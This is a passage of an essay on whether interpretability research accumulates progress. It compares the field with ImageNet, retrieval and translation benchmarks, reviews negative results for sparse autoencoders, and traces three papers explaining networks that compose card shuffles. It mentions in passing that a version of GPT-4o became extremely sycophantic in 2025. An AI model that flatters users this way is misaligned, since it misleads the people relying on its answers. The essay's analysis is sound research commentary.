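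Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers that used every word of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such classifiers beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets when the ordinary ones used the model's activity on the last word only, but on 8.7% when both used every word.

In the same study, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer SAE designs were better than older ones at this task. Across eight versions from October 2023 to December 2024, performance rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence on whether the designs' small gains added up, and it suggests that they did little for classification. The researchers call their study one data point and say they don't mean it as a wholesale critique of SAEs.

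### Failed accumulation or a working filter

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Lewis Smith and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. According to Chanin, their results on a safety-relevant classification task agreed with those of AxBench and of Kantamneni and colleagues.

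One can read this as a failure to accumulate. Developers spent more than a year refining SAEs, judging them chiefly by how well they reconstructed model activations, before anyone ran broad comparisons with simple alternatives. If such comparisons had been routine, researchers might have learned much earlier that the refinements did little for steering or classification.

But a field also makes progress by finding out what doesn't work, and here that happened fairly fast. AxBench appeared about 15 months after the first of the designs in Kantamneni and colleagues' timeline, while document retrieval went a decade before anyone checked whether its gains accumulated. The researchers who reported these negative results had also built much of what they criticised. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the lead author of the papers that introduced JumpReLU and another SAE design, was a co-author of both Kantamneni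 and colleagues' study and the DeepMind post. The 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled to test SAEs also proved useful, becoming the basis of sae-probes, the most reliable metric in Chanin's audit.

DeepMind continued some work on SAEs and released a second Gemma Scope collection in 2025. This was probably sensible, because an unfair benchmark can lead researchers to abandon a useful method. The evidence against SAEs is strongest for steering a model towards a named concept and for classifying text, and most of it comes from models with no more than 9 billion parameters. SAE features also did no better than raw neurons on average in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

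The most direct defence, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), follows up the complaint about bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tested them with AxBench's scoring. On several sites, SAE steering came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, but it still trailed prompting.

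Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that labels explain part of the poor steering scores, though the comparison with LoRA is loose. They took the LoRA figure from AxBench, which had used different concepts, and they tested only features that had matched a tag well. Their concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the automatic labels. The gap between SAEs and prompting in the rating for including the concept is a fairer measure of improvement, and it mostly closed. They regard steering with SAEs as a form of controlled damage to the model, so they don't recommend it for products, but they value it as a way to check explanations. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

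AxBench and the 113 classification tasks all start from a concept the researchers already had in mind, so they don't test whether SAEs can reveal something in a model that nobody had thought to check. An SAE might do this because it learns its features without being told what to look for. Difference in means and the other supervised methods work only if someone names a concept and supplies examples of it.

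## Which comparisons between fields are fair

People who complain that interpretability accumulates too little usually compare it with ImageNet, which is about the worst comparison they could pick. They remember the contest because it succeeded, and they remember its best years, when anyone could check its answers by looking at a photograph. Machine translation in the first years after its researchers began to share tests is a much better match. Interpretability still lags in that comparison, but by less, and the remaining gap is largely due to nobody knowing the right answers to interpretability's questions.

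### The cases side by side

| | Image classification | Document retrieval | Machine translation | Brain-Score | MIB | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Human labels, some wrong | Human relevance judgments, incomplete | Ratings by bilingual people | Brain recordings, but no known mechanism | One planted circuit, none in real models | Artificial data for some metrics, none in real models |
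| First shared benchmark | 1990s (MNIST), 2010 (ImageNet contest) | Early 1990s | 2005 | 2018 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Competitors | 11 teams in 2010, 36 in 2014 | 108 papers in a decade, on 83 test collections | 10–15 groups a year by 2007 | 25 networks in 2018 | 4 teams in 2025 | 7 designs in 2025 |
| Cost of an entry | High | Low | Low at first | Low with a ready-trained network | Low on small models | High if repeated enough to be reliable |
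| Was the metric validated? | Three error measures agreed, but label errors later set a limit | Partly, since missing judgments can mislead | Yearly since 2007, with poor results for BLEU | High scorers failed controlled experiments | On one planted circuit | Most metrics were noisy and two were unfit for use |
| Did rankings replicate? | Yes, except near-ties | Gains over weak systems often vanished on strong ones | Human raters overturned part of the 2025 automatic ranking | They changed with the recordings | Partly, depending on the metric | Only for large differences |
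| Product | Method | Method | Method | Finding | Method, plus a finding in one track | Method |

The resources a benchmark requires affect how many groups can take part. Recht and colleagues note that many research groups were long unable to run experiments with new ImageNet designs. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) describes how the translation organisers gave every team a working baseline system, Moses, to make it easier to take part. MIB also requires few resources, because a team can submit results for GPT-2 alone. Comparing sparse autoencoders takes more computing, because the comparison has to allow for noise. Chanin needed 12 training runs, each on 300 million words or word pieces, to compare four similar designs.

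The last row matters most for the complaint about interpretability. Both of its benchmarks mainly rank methods, as ImageNet did, so comparing them with ImageNet is reasonable in that respect. But critics who say the field accumulates little often mean findings about models, and those mostly don't appear on either leaderboard. A lot of the field does produce methods. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences, and 77% proposed a new one. (The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of answers.)

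A fair comparison therefore has to compare methods with methods or findings with findings. It should also match the fields on age and access to correct answers, choose both fields by the same rule, and count gains wherever they occur.

### Matching the ages

MIB appeared in April 2025, so it was 20 months old in December 2026. At that age, the ImageNet contest had run twice, with modest gains and fewer teams the second time. Russakovsky and colleagues list 11 teams in 2010 and four in 2011, the same number that entered MIB's shared task. A new ImageNet task in 2011, which also required programs to locate the object, drew "two brave entries". The winning classification error fell by only 2.4 percentage points between the two contests, and AlexNet was still months away.

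Shared evaluation developed faster in machine translation. The field's first shared task, in 2005, scored entries by BLEU alone. A year later, Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, also had people rate the output for fluency (how natural it sounded) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept). By 2007 the organisers were testing metrics against human ratings, and 10 to 15 groups took part each year. Interpretability has fewer regular competitors at a similar age, and its check on SAEBench had no human ratings of the right answer to rely on.

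On the other hand, Chanin's audit came early, about a year after SAEBench, whereas the rebuilt ImageNet test set came nine years after the first ImageNet contest.

In the early years of the machine translation contest, most teams were refining statistical systems, which neural ones replaced about a decade later. The contest continued after that change, and so did the practice of checking metrics against human judgments. An interpretability benchmark could also remain useful even if researchers abandon the methods that now lead it.

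These comparisons depend on the starting date chosen for each field. Image classification had MNIST more than a decade before the ImageNet contest, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was already evaluating translation systems before 2006. MIB had predecessors too, though Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out in *MIB* (2025) that these compared methods within one family or on particular models and tasks. Matching the fields by their best-known contests flatters interpretability somewhat, because the older fields had more practice with shared data.

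The comparison changes if each field's age is counted from the start of research. Orgad and colleagues defend interpretability as an early-stage field whose objects of study took their current form only in the past five years. But Barez and colleagues trace attempts to understand what networks learn back to the 1980s. In 1991, for example, Jeffrey Elman plotted how a small network's internal state changed as it read a sentence word by word. Translation research was also decades old when its shared tasks began, so counting both fields from their first benchmark is reasonable if the question is what benchmarks do for a field.

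Years are also a poor measure of effort. According to *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading natural language processing conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. If more people work on interpretability now than worked on machine translation in its early days, 20 months of work should produce more than it did then, and a slow start is harder to excuse.

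### Who can check the answers

Image classification never had perfect ground truth. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong. Based on human checks, it estimates that 36% of the labels were wrong, while estimates from model judges ranged from 37% to 58%. Selecting pictures that models fail on also tends to select pictures with wrong labels. But people could find these errors by looking at the pictures again, whereas nobody can tell whether a proposed circuit in Llama is the right one just by looking at the model.

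In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Furman concludes from this difference that understanding deep learning "isn't a leaderboard sport". Researchers who build models can use quick experiments and weak statistics because a public score soon exposes ideas that don't work. Furman thinks interpretability researchers have inherited these habits without the score that made them safe. Furman's examples include the study of single neurons, SAEs, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network supposedly relied on. Furman says each became popular and then stalled when follow-up work showed that the insights were mostly noise, easy to fake, or true only in hand-picked cases.

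Furman calls this a risk of "negative progress", because other researchers have to spend time debunking the results. He concedes that the verdict on these methods may be a bit harsh. The proposed remedy is for researchers to ask, before publishing, where they could be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

One of InterpBench's developers replied that models with planted mechanisms could supply the missing ground truth. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, and tests on them separate some methods. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, was substantially better at finding the planted circuits than subnetwork probing, an older technique, but its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-IG.

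Furman agreed that this research was valuable but didn't think it solved the problem. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a realistically trained model has learned, and a model they force to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble an ordinary one. So they can't simply try to raise their InterpBench scores, as developers do with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

MIB's results give this worry some support. Arad and colleagues report scores for five versions of edge attribution patching on a planted circuit and on three shared combinations of real model and task. The ranking of the five versions by how well they found the planted circuit has zero correlation with their ranking by average circuit-model distance (CMD) on the real models. The versions that came second and last on the planted circuit swapped places on the real models.

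A random ordering of connections did worst on both tests, so both can detect a useless method. Five methods and one planted circuit are also very little evidence. But if the disagreement is real, either the planted circuit is unlike natural ones or CMD is a poor guide to the true circuit, and nobody can yet tell which. InterpBench argues that a method which fails on its models won't be faithful on leading language models. That is plausible only if planted circuits are at least as easy to find as natural ones, because a good method might also fail on an oddly built model.

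As a partial solution, Furman mentions training small models normally on tasks that only a few algorithms can solve. One example is the network that learned clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms. Its developers hadn't built in that method, but the task was simple enough for researchers to work out how the network did it. These models avoid forced training but are much smaller and simpler than the language models people want to understand.

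Furman is too generous to benchmarks, though. Retrieval researchers had human judgments and a standard score, yet they kept using weak baselines for years, as did metric learning researchers. A public score reveals that an idea is bad only if somebody compares that idea with the best alternative under the same conditions. Interpretability researchers could do much of this now, without knowing the true circuit, by testing their methods against prompting and other simple techniques.

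Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar argument about explainability as a whole. They think explainability is unlikely to follow deep learning's path, in which methods came before theory, because deep learning had measurable gains in prediction to guide it, while explainability lacks a clear sign of progress. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share said explanations had helped them significantly, so some people benefit from explanations without a reliable way to tell good ones from bad.

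### Famous successes and average fields

Furman's examples of useful benchmarks are ImageNet, MMLU and SWE-bench (a test of software repair). All three are famous, and few people compare interpretability with the many benchmarks that hardly anyone used.

Some arithmetic shows how much this selection matters. Suppose ten fields each adopt a benchmark, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a success like ImageNet's. The chance of at least one success is

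1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

An explanatory field with the same prospects, chosen before anyone knows how it will turn out, has only a 0.10 chance of success. It will usually look worse than whichever of the ten succeeded, even though benchmarks made no difference.

Defenders of interpretability sometimes make the same mistake. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) encourages his colleagues by listing fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks before their recent success. Nobody keeps a list of the fields that seemed irrelevant and stayed that way, so these examples don't show how often such fields turn out to matter.

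Comparing typical papers avoids this problem. Mosbach and colleagues used the citation success index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. A few very popular papers can't dominate this measure. For 2023, an interpretability or analysis paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models had better than even odds against interpretability papers that year. This is evidence that typical interpretability papers attract attention, but it doesn't show that the research accumulates, since researchers can cite a popular idea for years without improving it.

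Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language research. Respondents who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did. This may be because insiders know the field better. Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that insiders judge it by the average paper, while outsiders mostly read the influential ones. They leave open which is the right way to judge a subfield, but a fair comparison has to judge the benchmark-driven field the same way.

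Selection can also happen within interpretability if researchers keep testing methods on tasks where those methods are known to work. Mueller and colleagues tried to limit this in MIB by choosing both tasks that researchers had studied extensively (names and arithmetic) and less-studied ones (multiple choice and school science questions).

### Gains on other fields' leaderboards

An interpretability finding may help someone build a better model, and the improvement then appears on a leaderboard for vision or language. Potts thinks critics overlook this. His examples include:

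- **Visualisation of image networks.** Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used it to find a design that led the field on ImageNet.
- **Induction heads.** These parts of a language model find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow again. Potts credits their discovery with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running summary of the text. Orgad and colleagues add that it directly influenced Mamba, a well-known model of this kind.
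- **Register tokens.** These extra slots give a vision transformer somewhere to keep information that doesn't belong to any one patch of the image. Potts credits them with improving such models.

Zeiler's winning 2013 entry also averaged several large networks, so its result doesn't show how much visualisation contributed. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the design process without visualisation.

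Potts also defines interpretability broadly, to include informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, such as the long study of attention that led to better models. By that standard, almost any improvement that began with someone investigating a fault would count as a benefit of interpretability, so the claim that interpretability helps could hardly be false. The induction head example is stronger because it links a specific mechanism to later designs that used it.

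He concedes more on safety, where he has no comparable success. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of the model's internals played a part.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for influence more systematically. They collected all papers from two leading natural language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier assigned the added papers to subfields. In two checks, it correctly identified whether a paper concerned interpretability 78% and 88% of the time, so the subfield totals are approximate.

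Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, though the same was true of other subfields of language research. Interpretability papers also often linked separate parts of the literature. The typical one lay on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers more often than the typical paper in any other subfield except large language models.

The survey suggests that this attention affected people's work. Among respondents outside interpretability, 60% had taken research ideas from it, and 65% had changed their view of what models can do. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. They considered it most important for work on bias and reasoning, while 31% thought it was not important for engineering large language models.

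Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of papers that one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced. More than a third of the influenced papers from outside interpretability proposed new methods, which is good evidence that interpretability sometimes affects how people build systems. The evidence from the most successful work is weaker, since 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

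Orgad and colleagues cite this study as showing that interpretability's influence is "predominantly conceptual", because most citations don't credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Their reading is not hostile, since Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers. It fits the finding that other researchers cite influential interpretability papers mostly as background. It is also compatible with the finding that a third of influenced papers proposed new methods, since those papers come from a much smaller group of citations.

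These results are hard to apply to research on circuits and SAEs. Mosbach and colleagues counted any work aimed at a deeper understanding of language systems, including tests of a model's biases and limits as well as studies of its internals. They left out the machine learning conferences and blogs where much mechanistic work appears. Their survey may also have attracted people who already liked the subject. The study therefore supports the claim that analysis in general has influenced language research, but it is weaker evidence about recent work on mechanisms.

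Interpretability and retrieval have also benefited from work in other fields. SAEs build on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out, and retrieval's big advance came from BERT, a general language model. Leaderboards record who improved a score, but the idea often came from someone else. If interpretability gets credit for helping Mamba, it should share credit for SAEs with sparse coding, and retrieval should share credit for BERT's gains with language modeling.

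### From most to least fair

Of the comparisons people could make, these six seem the most useful to rank.

1. **Interpretability methods since 2025 and translation methods soon after 2005.** Both groups were developing methods, had only recently begun to compete and relied on proxy metrics that needed checking. The main inequality is that translation had bilingual raters.
2. **Interpretability findings and findings in visual neuroscience.** Both fields want to explain a system whose mechanisms nobody knows. Neuroscience is older, but interpretability researchers can record and change any part of an open model. Potts argues that this should make their job easier than a biologist's, so equal progress would be a disappointing result for interpretability.
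3. **Typical interpretability papers and typical papers elsewhere in language research.** Mosbach and colleagues matched papers by year and avoided picking famous successes. This would rank higher if citations measured accumulation.
4. **MIB and the first two ImageNet contests.** The ages match and both produced methods, but ImageNet had labels that people could check and drew on a longer history of shared image datasets. It is also a contest that people know about because of what happened next.
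5. **Interpretability and document retrieval before 2009.** This is a useful warning about weak baselines. But retrieval had human relevance judgments and many more years of shared tests, and people cite that period because its gains didn't add up, so it is a selected failure.
6. **Interpretability and ImageNet from 2012 to 2017.** This sets a new and uncertain set of tests against the best years of an unusually successful benchmark with checkable answers. It also gives image classification full credit for the 2013 winner, which interpretability helped to design.

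## Whether benchmark gains are the right standard for explanations

A fair comparison between fields would still leave open whether interpretability should pursue benchmark scores. Philosophers of science disagree about what progress is. On the accounts that best suit explanations, progress requires knowledge or understanding, which a score alone can't provide. Interpretability researchers have made this kind of progress without a leaderboard in at least one case, the study of small networks trained on group operations. Over 20 months, three papers proposed an explanation, disputed it and merged the rival versions into a better one. But two conflicting explanations passed peer review along the way, which is why many people want shared tests.

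### Four accounts of progress

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), described most science as puzzle-solving. Scientists in a settled field share theories and model solutions, which they use to decide what to work on and what an answer should look like, and they progress by solving more puzzles. A benchmark is nearly an ideal puzzle of this kind, because everyone knows the rules and can see who has done better. But researchers have to agree on the puzzle first. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", since basic questions remain open, such as how to divide a network into parts. A benchmark might help researchers agree, as DARPA's contests did in speech recognition, but it might also lead them to agree on the wrong puzzle.

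In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan proposed judging a theory by the problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. The theory doesn't have to be true. Alexander Bird objected in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) with a medieval example. Scholars once believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, so on Laudan's view they made progress when Nicole Oresme proposed an explanation of how. Bird holds that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so a claim has to be true and well supported to count.

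Finn Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) that science progresses when people can correctly explain or predict more about something. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, relied on a theory of molecules that physicists still disputed. Dellsén counts the explanation as progress immediately, while on Bird's account it became progress only once experiments had confirmed the theory.

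| Account | What would count in interpretability | Is a rising score enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn: puzzles solved | Finding a smaller circuit for a task the field accepts as a good test | Yes, once researchers agree on the test |
| Laudan: problems solved | Explaining why a model fails at some sums, without raising worse difficulties | Yes, if the task matters and the method creates no new anomalies |
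| Bird: knowledge | Establishing what a particular component does | Only as knowledge of which method scores higher |
| Dellsén: understanding | Being able to explain or predict more of what a model does | Only if people can use the method to do that |

Matryoshka Attribution set a record score on the MIB leaderboard. On Laudan's account, the method solved one problem, since its circuits recover correct answers at small sizes, and created another, since they behave very differently from the full models. Bird would say that researchers now know the method scores higher on one measure. The result adds little to understanding in Dellsén's sense until somebody uses those circuits to explain something.

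In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue that what people learn from benchmarks also becomes obsolete, because knowing how to score well on a test is useless once the field retires it. By contrast, they say, induction heads, which researchers described in GPT-2, are still relevant to GPT-4. Outsiders can't examine GPT-4 to confirm this. The contrast is also too sharp. Benchmark scores soon stop mattering, but methods developed for a benchmark can last, as residual connections did after the ImageNet contest that made them famous ended.

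Protein structure prediction shows how far scores can rise without an explanation. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, organisers hand out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not published. The main score averages the percentages of a predicted protein's building blocks that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020. In a 2012 review, Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided the protein-folding problem into three questions: what physical forces make a sequence take its shape, how it gets there so fast, and whether a computer can predict the result. AlphaFold largely answered the last one. It learned from finished structures and outputs a finished structure, and the CASP score doesn't depend on how a real protein reaches its shape. Kuhn and Laudan would call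 this progress. So would Bird, since biologists now know many more structures. Dellsén could also count the predictions as progress, but the folding process itself remains unexplained.

### Two explanations of one network

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The example here is S₅, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. A small network with one hidden layer receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. There are only 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test every input, and mathematicians already understand the task completely.

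Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built on the earlier finding that a network doing clock arithmetic used Fourier transforms. They noticed that this was a special case of something more general. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. A representation is called irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works like this:

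1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. It scores each possible answer c by tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is highest when c is the right answer.

The evidence looked strong. In their main network, two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the output cut the network's error on test examples by 70%. The tables that encode the inputs used only 17 of a possible 120 independent dimensions, and the two representations need exactly 17.

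Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, they found that neurons sort shuffles into cosets. For the neurons in the example below, a coset is the set of all shuffles that send a given position to the same place.

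Suppose a neuron checks whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves that card somewhere, and the second shuffle must then move it from there to position 5. The neuron assigns a value to each shuffle:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first shuffle sends the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if the second shuffle moves a card from here to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

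If the two positions match, the values cancel and the neuron does not fire. If the first shuffle sends the card to position 2 but the second brings the card in position 4 to position 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts card 1 in position 5. The neuron also does not fire when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any shuffle.

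Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks trained on S₅. Removing the neurons that showed no preference for cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's values cut accuracy to zero, because the values no longer cancelled, but reversing both did no harm. When the researchers made the neurons respond to negative sums as well as positive ones, the networks' error fell. This makes sense if the neurons detect cancellation, but the matrix account doesn't predict it.

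Both explanations fit well because both depend on how many cards c and the right answer put in the same place. For the 4×4 representation that the main network relied on, the trace in step 3 equals that number minus one. Under the coset explanation, the score of c depends on how many cosets it shares with the right answer, which for these 25 checks equals the number of matching cards. The right answer gets 4 on the first count and 5 on the second, and an answer with two cards swapped gets 2 and 3. Because the two counts always differ by one, comparing them with the network's outputs could not have told the explanations apart. Stander and colleagues give a more general version of this argument and conclude that most of the original evidence fits cosets equally well.

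MIB's circuit track would probably not have distinguished the two explanations either, because they involve largely the same neurons but differ on what those neurons do.

### What the third paper kept and corrected

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same kind of network in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They kept the main observation from each earlier paper: in all the networks they studied, every neuron draws on a single irreducible representation and gives the same value to all shuffles in a coset.

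They explained the two together with what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only permute. For the shuffles of four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron, which each shuffle rotates or reflects so that corners land on corners. For five cards, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron tracks one of these vectors for each input, so it responds identically to all shuffles that have the same effect on that vector, and those shuffles form a coset.

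Neither earlier paper had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left it unexplained how the network could multiply matrices, and the coset account didn't say why neurons settled on useful values instead of any others that cancel. In Wu and colleagues' account, a neuron adds

−bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

to the score of a possible answer z. Here x and y are the two inputs, b and b′ are vectors from the set, a is a vector that all neurons in the circuit share, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of b and b′, or 25 for a set of five vectors. Added together, their contributions depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the shuffle that changes nothing exactly when z is the right answer.

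This also solved a puzzle from the first paper. S₅ has two different four-dimensional representations, and networks learned one much more often than the other, though they seemed equally complicated. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the rare one, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Networks more often learned representations whose smallest ρ-sets had fewer vectors.

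### Measuring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations, reasoning that someone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Their procedure, adapted from a method by Jason Gross and colleagues, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that lead could differ in the real one. If the lead is 10 and can differ by at most 6, the real network must be right on that input, but if it could differ by 12, there is no guarantee. The share of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a good explanation should give a high guarantee in little time.

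They trained 100 networks on S₅ and got these averages:

| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The 50.4% combines about half the networks, for which the guarantee was close to 100%, with the rest, for which it was zero. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a zero guarantee departed from the explanation, either because some pairs of vectors had no neuron or because the neurons didn't share the same a. Among the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues hadn't realised how incomplete their understanding was until the proofs failed. They could not have learned this from the ordinary evidence, because all 100 networks showed the properties that the earlier papers had described.

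The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to translate a rival's informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they admit that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Their case against Stander and colleagues' interventions is stronger. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that couldn't have been working as the coset account described, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests is weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

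### Accumulation without a leaderboard

Across these three papers, researchers reused one another's set-ups, kept the findings that held up, and dropped or qualified the claims that didn't. The final explanation covers more than either of the first two. This research is cumulative by any sensible definition except rising scores on a shared task. The observations that all three groups can now support meet Bird's standard, and the final explanation meets Dellsén's because it explains things that the earlier accounts couldn't. Laudan would subtract from this progress the half of the networks that remain unexplained.

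Chughtai and colleagues found that the order in which networks learned representations varied between runs and looked arbitrary. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that in certain simplified networks the order depends on how the inputs are encoded. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation for any finite group. This had been observed in 2023, but the proof applies to networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of using ReLU. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) builds on the coset work to study how networks keep track of a changing state.

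In a similar dispute over clock arithmetic, researchers had described two mechanisms, the "clock" and the "pizza", that seemed to be different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one procedure, in which neurons respond to approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together when one counts in steps of a certain size. They checked this on networks of one to four layers.

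There are good reasons not to expect the same elsewhere. Every researcher could train the same network with little compute, test all its inputs and draw on more than a century of mathematics, yet Stander and colleagues still found the project hard and were surprised by the result. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model. Wu and colleagues also worked hard for a guarantee that saved about a second and a half of computing. Some of the findings may carry over, since Marchetti and colleagues cite studies that found related Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic. This case is also hand-picked, like the successes that make benchmark-driven fields look good. It shows that interpretability can accumulate without a leaderboard, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

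### What benchmarks may starve

Lotfi and colleagues make a general case against relying on benchmarks. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can also find second uses. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the method that trains modern neural networks, comes from a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that never mentioned neural networks. But an idea has to survive until someone finds its second use. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely, because an idea that doesn't raise a score is hard to publish or fund.

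They quote Benjamin Recht, who led the ImageNet retest, making a related point in a 2024 commentary on Donoho's essay. Recht compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Something similar has already happened in interpretability. Reconstruction accuracy gave SAE developers a score to improve, but improving it turned out to help little with steering or classification.

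The weak point of the exaptation argument is that nobody can see the ideas that were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that all their examples eventually succeeded. They reply that people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will matter, which is reasonable but doesn't show how much protection to provide. One of their examples counts against their argument. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to fool another, made no claim to produce better images than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

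Interpretability also doesn't yet face much of the pressure they describe. The first two papers on group operations beat no benchmark, yet both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. The greater danger is that if interpretability adopted the tests used in the rest of machine learning, it would also adopt the publishing rule that goes with them.

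Lotfi and colleagues' second argument applies more directly to interpretability. They argue that whether a system is aligned, safe or interpretable depends on standards that people have to work out together, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird is a fact that doesn't depend on who is asking. Benchmarks worked well for factual questions like the one about the bird because decades of use gave people confidence that scores tracked real progress. Nobody has shown that scores track real progress on alignment, safety or interpretability.

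That is only partly true of interpretability. Whether the S₅ networks multiply matrices is a factual question, and researchers got closer to the answer through experiments, without negotiating over standards. But people do have to decide which explanation they want. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one. They also doubt that a neural network has a single correct division into parts. If they are right, a benchmark can't score explanations against a single correct one, but it could still score how well they support prediction and intervention, which is how Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge them. On that view, the high Brain-Score of a network that fails controlled experiments shows a flaw in that benchmark but doesn't justify giving up on testing.

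### What happens without a shared test

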